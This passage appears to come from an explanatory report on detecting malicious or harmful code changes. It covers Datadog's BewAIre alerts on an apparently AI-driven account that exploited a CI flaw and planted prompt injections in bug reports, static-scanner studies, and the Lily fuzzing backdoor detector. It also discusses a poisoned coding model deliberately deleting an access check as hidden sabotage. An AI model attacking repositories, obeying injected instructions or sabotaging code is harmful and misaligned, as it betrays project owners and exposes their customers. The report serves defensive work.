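BewAIre has also caught a real attack as it happened. In late February 2026, a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw began attacking open-source projects through their automated builds. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) reports that hackerbot-claw ran its own code in five of the seven repositories it targeted.

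One of its targets was a Datadog repository with a CI flaw that let an unreviewed pull request run a command. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper describe the sequence of events on 27 February in *When an AI agent came knocking*.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:26:25 | The attacker opens a pull request |
| 05:26:42 | Datadog's CI runs the attacker's command, which fails |
| 05:26:58 | BewAIre alerts the security team |
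| 05:44:30 | The attacker opens a second pull request |
| 05:44:45 | The CI runs the command again, this time successfully |
| 05:46:45 | The attacker uses its new access to add a harmless commit |
| 16:28:00 | Datadog merges a fix for the flaw |

BewAIre flagged both pull requests. The first alert came 33 seconds after the pull request opened, much sooner than a human reviewer would normally have looked at it. But the command had already run 16 seconds before the alert, and only its failure prevented a breach. The alert didn't stop the second attempt either, because the flaw was still there 17 minutes later.

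Datadog's permission rules limited the damage. The attacker could add its commit to a new branch, but could not change the main branch or the tags that mark releases. The CI could not approve pull requests, and no critical secrets were exposed. To prevent this kind of attack, a company has to keep its CI from running untrusted code with powerful permissions, since even a fast reviewer may finish too late.

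The catch is good evidence that BewAIre works outside its test set, but it was a fairly easy case. The account was a week old and had no followers, and the change contained a disguised command where no command belonged. Someone trying to hide sabotage in ordinary work would leave fewer clues.

The attacker also planted prompt injections in two bug reports for another Datadog repository. A Claude-based workflow that sorts such reports recognised the injections and ignored them. Datadog's testers have tried to fool BewAIre with prompt injections, but Lamb and colleagues don't report how often this worked. Hamsen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of a successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6, so even a strong model needs other protections.

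### Malicious changes and harmful mistakes

BewAIre is less suited to catching the deleted administrator check because it focuses on malice. In *Detect source code attacks with Datadog Code Threat Detection*, Qian, Blazquez and Hamsen distinguish malicious changes from vulnerabilities, which they define as unintended flaws. Their product looks for signs such as disguised code, attempts to steal passwords or keys, and tampering with CI, none of which are present in the deletion.

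BewAIre might still flag it, since Datadog's simulated attacks include subtle changes that give someone extra permissions. But Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that a legitimate change to permissions can look just like abuse. And because BewAIre classifies changes by whether they are malicious, "benign" would be the right answer if the agent deleted the check by mistake, even though customers could now read each other's invoices.

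If a poisoned model deleted the check deliberately, the diff would be the same, and the metadata might make the change look safer. An account with no history is a useful warning sign, but a company's own coding agent may have made thousands of harmless changes under the same name. BewAIre's investigating agent could search that history and find nothing wrong.

A company could instead ask the model to flag any change that weakens access control, whatever the author intended. This would cover mistakes as well as sabotage but raise more alerts. If 1% of Datadog's pull requests loosened a permission for a good reason, the system would flag about 100 harmless changes a week instead of three. A security team would have to refer most of these to the developers who own the code.

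## Static scanners and Lily: automated analysis of changed code

Datadog's detector relies on a language model's judgement, but conventional programs can check changed code too. Static analysis searches code for known bad patterns without running it, and many teams already use it in CI. But static scanners miss many vulnerabilities, and most of their warnings are about something else. Lily, a research tool from 2026, runs the old and new versions of a program and looks for suspicious differences in behaviour. It caught backdoors in about 90% of its test runs on single commits and raised very few false alarms, but the test included only 13 different backdoors.

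### What scanners find in vulnerable commits

The simplest scanners look for risky text, such as a call to a function that often causes memory errors. More advanced ones, such as CodeQL, store the program in a database and trace how data moves through the code. They can then detect, for example, when user input ends up inside a database command.

Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review*, tested five free scanners on the kind of changes that reviewers receive, using 815 commits that had contributed to 319 vulnerabilities in 92 C and C++ projects. A scanner got credit for a commit if it gave any warning in a vulnerable function, one that developers later changed to fix the problem. The researchers also counted how often such a warning named the right broad type of problem.

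| Scanner | Any warning in a vulnerable function | Warning of the right type |
|---|---|---|
| Flawfinder | 52% | 38% |
| CodeQL | 46% | 11% |
| Infer | 33% | 6% |
| CodeChecker | 25% | 4% |
| Cppcheck | 4% | 1% |
| All five together | 78% | not reported |

The combined 78% is less impressive than it looks, because a warning in the right function may have nothing to do with the vulnerability. When Charoenwet and colleagues examined 400 warnings from vulnerable functions, only 7% matched both the vulnerability and its line, 17% matched one of the two, and 76% matched neither. A reviewer would have to read about 14 of these warnings to find one that matched both, not counting warnings in harmless functions.

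In the remaining 22% of commits, none of the five scanners gave a warning in a vulnerable function. Some of the missed flaws were simple, such as a loop that didn't check the length of its input. A scanner's rule matches particular ways of writing a mistake and may miss a slightly different version.

The access control results are the most relevant to the deleted administrator check. Of the 38 commits with this type of flaw, CodeQL gave a matching warning for one, and the other scanners gave none. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) lists missing authorization checks among the flaws that pattern-based rules cannot detect. The code that displays an invoice looks normal after the deletion, so a general rule has no bad pattern to find. The company could probably write its own rule requiring every function that shows invoices to call the check, but somebody would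 have to think of it beforehand.

Scanners can still help a reviewer decide what to read first. Charoenwet and colleagues sorted the changed functions in each commit by their warnings. With CodeQL's warnings and the best sorting method, a reviewer would read 13% less code before reaching the first vulnerable function. Average scan times ranged from 20 seconds to 45 minutes across the tools, so the results would often be ready before a reviewer started.

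### Similar warnings before and after a fix

All the commits in that study had contributed to a vulnerability, so it couldn't measure how often scanners flag a harmless commit. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, came closer to measuring this by comparing vulnerable code with repaired code. They collected 20,000 versions of code, half vulnerable and half fixed, from 1,116 C and C++ projects. They counted a version as flagged if a scanner gave at least one warning that met the study's criteria in the files that the fix changed.

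| Scanner and year of release | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2024 | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| CodeQL, 2026 | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2021 | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Infer, 2024 | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

Every scanner except the 2024 release of Infer flagged fixed code about as often as vulnerable code, so their flags gave almost no information about whether the vulnerability was present. The newest CodeQL release has nearly three times the detection rate of the 2021 release, but its false positive rate rose just as much.

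This test is demanding because a fixed version is usually almost identical to the vulnerable one, and a warning about it may point to some other real defect. A team that scans small, ordinary changes wouldn't necessarily get warnings on 21% of them. The table is better evidence that the detection rates are inflated, since many of the flags on vulnerable versions would have appeared even without the vulnerability.

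A scan with no warnings can also mislead. Tang and colleagues found that Semgrep had trouble reading some of the code or timed out on it in 79% of its cases, yet every run reported success.

Scanners do no better on code written by AI. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), researchers manually checked each AI-generated sample for one particular weakness and judged 61% of the samples secure. Semgrep's results matched theirs on 65% of the samples. CodeQL's matched on 61%, the same rate as a tool that called every sample secure.

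Better rules can remove many of the false alarms. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) describes changes to CodeQL's rules for Java that eliminated 81.8% of the false positives the researchers reviewed. They chose the ten rules with the most false positives, so the gain across all rules would probably be smaller.

Scanners tend to miss backdoors. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 static analyzers for security, found that the tools mostly detect low-level coding mistakes. It lists supply chain risks, which include backdoors in other people's software, among the problems researchers have neglected. Only 11.8% of the tools are claimed to have found at least one exploitable vulnerability.

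A scanner built specifically for backdoors also did poorly. In *ROSA*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025) collected 17 backdoors, seven of them real, and tested Stringer, an existing static tool, which found four. Their own tool, ROSA, found all 17 by running the programs, and took an hour and a half on average.

### Fuzzing and system calls

ROSA and Lily, which came later, both rely on fuzzing, which tests a program automatically by running it on a huge number of generated inputs. The fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs and changes them slightly at random. If a changed input makes the program run code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer saves it and generates more inputs from it. The fuzzer gradually reaches more of the program this way, without anyone writing tests for each part. Google's free fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, had helped developers fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities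 by August 2023.

An ordinary fuzzer looks mainly for crashes and memory errors. A well-made backdoor causes neither when someone uses it, so a fuzzer needs some other sign that the program has done something wrong.

ROSA and Lily use system calls as that sign. A program has to go through the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network, and each such request is a system call. For example, if a secret password gives an intruder control of a server, the program has to make system calls that it wouldn't make after an ordinary wrong password.

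ROSA suits a one-time audit. It can take hours, and a person has to examine an average of seven suspicious behaviours for each program. Lily checks each new change as it arrives, so it has to be much faster and raise far fewer false alarms.

### How Lily compares two versions

Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, designed Lily to run either in CI, on each commit, or when someone adopts a new release of outside software. It works in four steps:

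1. Lily builds a baseline of normal behaviour. It runs the new version on inputs saved from fuzzing earlier versions and records which types of system call the program makes for each input. This set of types is the input's profile.
2. A fuzzer generates new inputs for the new version, for ten minutes in the main tests.
3. Lily compares the profile of each input that the fuzzer saves with the baseline. If the profile is not in the baseline, Lily runs the same input on the old version. It raises an alarm only if the old version doesn't produce that profile either.
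4. Lily finds the changed lines that ran for the suspicious input and the lines that led to the unusual system calls. It reports these lines along with the input, so that a person can reproduce the behaviour.

The behaviour therefore has to be both unusual for the new version and absent from the old one. Suppose a developer adds a feature that writes every request to a log file. This behaviour is new, but it also appears when Lily runs the new version on the saved inputs, so it becomes part of the baseline. A rare error may make the program do something unusual, but if the old version does the same thing, the change didn't cause it.

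Lily doesn't read the description of a change or any argument for it, so an author's explanation can't affect its alarms. By contrast, the agent at myNetwork nearly talked Sinan Can Demir out of an alarm. Lily has no language model, so a prompt injection wouldn't affect it either. It also doesn't share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code.

For example, someone put a backdoor in a vsFTPd download in 2011. It gave full control of the server to anyone who entered a certain kind of username. When Kokkonis and colleagues fuzzed the compromised release, the fuzzer eventually generated such a username. The program then made a combination of system calls that never appeared in the baseline, and the previous release didn't make that combination when given the same username.

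The two releases differed by 1,407 lines in five files. Lily's report reduced this to seven lines in one file, which showed the program waiting for a connection and then letting whoever connected run commands. A reviewer could recognise this as a backdoor without reading the rest of the changes. That is much more help than the general warning Braz and colleagues gave their reviewers.

### Results on 13 open-source projects

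Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on software from 13 open-source projects, including PHP, OpenSSL and SQLite. For harmless changes, they used 432 commits from 12 of the projects and 50 updates between releases that appeared in Debian or Ubuntu. For harmful changes, they made one backdoored commit per project and added the same 13 backdoors to the 50 release updates. Fuzzing is partly random, so they ran Lily 20 times on each change, for ten minutes each time.

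| | Single commits | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored changes: runs that raised an alarm | 233 of 260 (90%) | 828 of 1,000 (83%) |
| Harmless changes: runs that raised an alarm | 17 of 8,640 (0.2%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |
| Harmless changes, if Lily required only new behaviour | 902 of 8,640 (10%) | 581 of 1,000 (58%) |
| Harmless changes, if Lily required only unusual behaviour | 1,168 of 8,640 (14%) | 199 of 1,000 (20%) |

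The last two rows show why Lily needs both conditions. Two releases in different versions of Debian can be years of work apart, so Lily would have raised an alarm in more than half the runs on harmless releases if new behaviour were the only condition.

At a rate of 0.2%, a project that merges 100 commits a week would get about one false alarm every five weeks. The rate varies between projects, and PHP's was 1.7%. PHP accounted for 12 of the 17 false alarms on commits, and all 12 came from large merges.

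The false alarms on releases were even more concentrated. Two updates to libsndfile, a sound library, produced 40 of the 43, because Lily flagged both in every run. The other 48 updates produced three false alarms in 960 runs, or 0.3%. Most maintainers would see almost none, but libsndfile's maintainers couldn't clear theirs by running Lily again.

Lily's average report on a backdoored release was between 1 and 12 lines long, depending on the program. For PHP, Lily reduced more than two million changed lines to 11. According to Kokkonis and colleagues, every report pointed to code that revealed the backdoor.

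### Would Lily have stopped three real attacks?

Three of the 13 backdoors came from real attacks on open-source projects. Kokkonis and colleagues conclude that Lily could have prevented all three, but they don't claim it could have prevented the XZ Utils backdoor.

| Attack | Where the backdoor was | How long it lasted | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProFTPD, 2010 | Official download | Three to four days | Daniel Austin, whose discovery someone else passed on to the project |
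| vsFTPd, 2011 | Official download | About three days | Someone who alerted the program's author |
| PHP, 2021 | Source code repository | About five hours, then less than two hours when the attacker restored it | Two maintainers |

The attack on PHP was the most dangerous in principle, because PHP ran about 79% of all websites, according to CNCF TAG Security's *Compromise of PHP's development team self-hosted Git server*. The attacker added two commits under the names of well-known maintainers and described them as typo fixes. PHP.Watch's *Update to recent git.php.net incident* (2021) notes that the backdoor was easy to recognise. The maintainers removed it twice on the same day, months before the code was due to appear in a release. Lily caught this backdoor in 80% of its runs on the commit, but detecting it this way would have saved the project only a few hours.

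Lily could have made more difference to the two compromised downloads, because nobody noticed them for days. The ProFTPD project's report dates the break-in to 28 November 2010 and the warning to 1 December, and Debian's *CVE-2010-20103* lists 2 December as the last day of distribution. For vsFTPd, *vsftpd download backdoored* includes an email by Moore (2011) with an estimate that the attacker replaced the file on 30 June or 1 July. Copies downloaded until 3 July contained the backdoor, according to NixOS's security tracker.

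In both cases, the attacker changed the files on the download server and left the project's repository alone, so running Lily on each commit would have found nothing. Someone would have had to run it on the finished release, which Kokkonis and colleagues suggest Linux distribution maintainers could do. This would protect people who get the software through a distribution, but not those who download it from the project. Threatpost's *Vsftpd FTP Server Download Site Compromised* quotes an analysis suggesting that no distribution had included the altered vsFTPd.

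Lily found the vsFTPd backdoor in all 60 of its runs on releases, but found the ProFTPD backdoor in only 34 of 80, so a single ten-minute run was more likely to miss it than catch it. Kokkonis and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the older releases' immature harnesses, the small programs that connect a fuzzer to the software it tests. With a newer harness, Lily caught the same backdoor in 70% of runs on the commit.

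More runs would help. If each had a 42.5% chance of finding the backdoor, at least one of five independent runs would find it about 94% of the time. Ten minutes is a reasonable limit for a commit that a developer is waiting to merge, but a distribution about to send a release to millions of machines can wait an hour.

### Thirteen backdoors and the code that fuzzing reaches

The 1,260 runs on backdoored changes all involve the same 13 backdoors, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Lily found each of these at least once. By a standard estimate, a tool that did so could still be unable to find up to about 20% of similar backdoors, however often it ran.

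That estimate also depends on the 13 backdoors being typical. Kokkonis and his colleagues made ten of them, originally to test ROSA, and chose or designed all 13 before building Lily. Every one makes unusual system calls when someone triggers it, which is what Lily looks for. They had little choice, since real examples are rare and hard to obtain. An independent set of backdoors would still be a much better test, as would a trial on live projects, which they leave to future work. They also tested Lily against deliberate evasion, with mixed results.

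Fuzzing also has to reach the backdoor before Lily can detect it. Across 337 commits that changed code, the fuzzer ran only about 32% of the changed lines on average, but coverage was close to complete for most commits with modern harnesses. The low average may make the false alarm rate on commits look better than it is, because code that never runs can't raise an alarm.

All 13 projects suit fuzzing unusually well. They are mostly programs and libraries that process files, commands or network messages, and all of them already had harnesses. A company's invoicing software may not have a harness, so to test it the developers would have to write one that sets up a database, creates customers and sends realistic requests.

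Lily can't find a backdoor that was already in the software when a team started using Lily. If both the old and new versions contain the backdoor, they behave the same way, and Lily treats the behaviour as safe. Kokkonis and colleagues recommend auditing a project once with ROSA and then using Lily for later changes. For a team with coding agents, this means running Lily from the start, or at least auditing what the agents have already written.

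### Harm that makes no unusual system call

Kokkonis and colleagues argue that any meaningful backdoor has to make system calls, because a program can't affect anything outside itself without them. This is true, but those calls can be ordinary. Lily compares only the types of call, so it doesn't distinguish reading one customer's invoice from reading another's.

Suppose the invoicing software had a good harness and Lily analysed the edit that deletes the administrator check. When a customer asks for someone else's invoice, the old version shows an error message, while the new version fetches and displays the invoice. The software makes the same types of system call whenever an administrator views an invoice. If the baseline includes an administrator viewing one, Lily would raise no alarm.

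Many other harmful edits would be just as hard for Lily to detect. If an agent introduced a rounding error that overcharges customers, or stored passwords with MD5, the software would read and write its database as before. Lily is much better suited to detecting backdoors that let someone run commands on a server or take over an account on the machine, as most of the 13 backdoors in the test do.

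A simple automated test that requests another customer's invoice from an ordinary account would detect the missing administrator check better than Lily or a static scanner. CI could run the test on every change in a few seconds, but only if someone had written it and the agent hadn't removed it along with the check.
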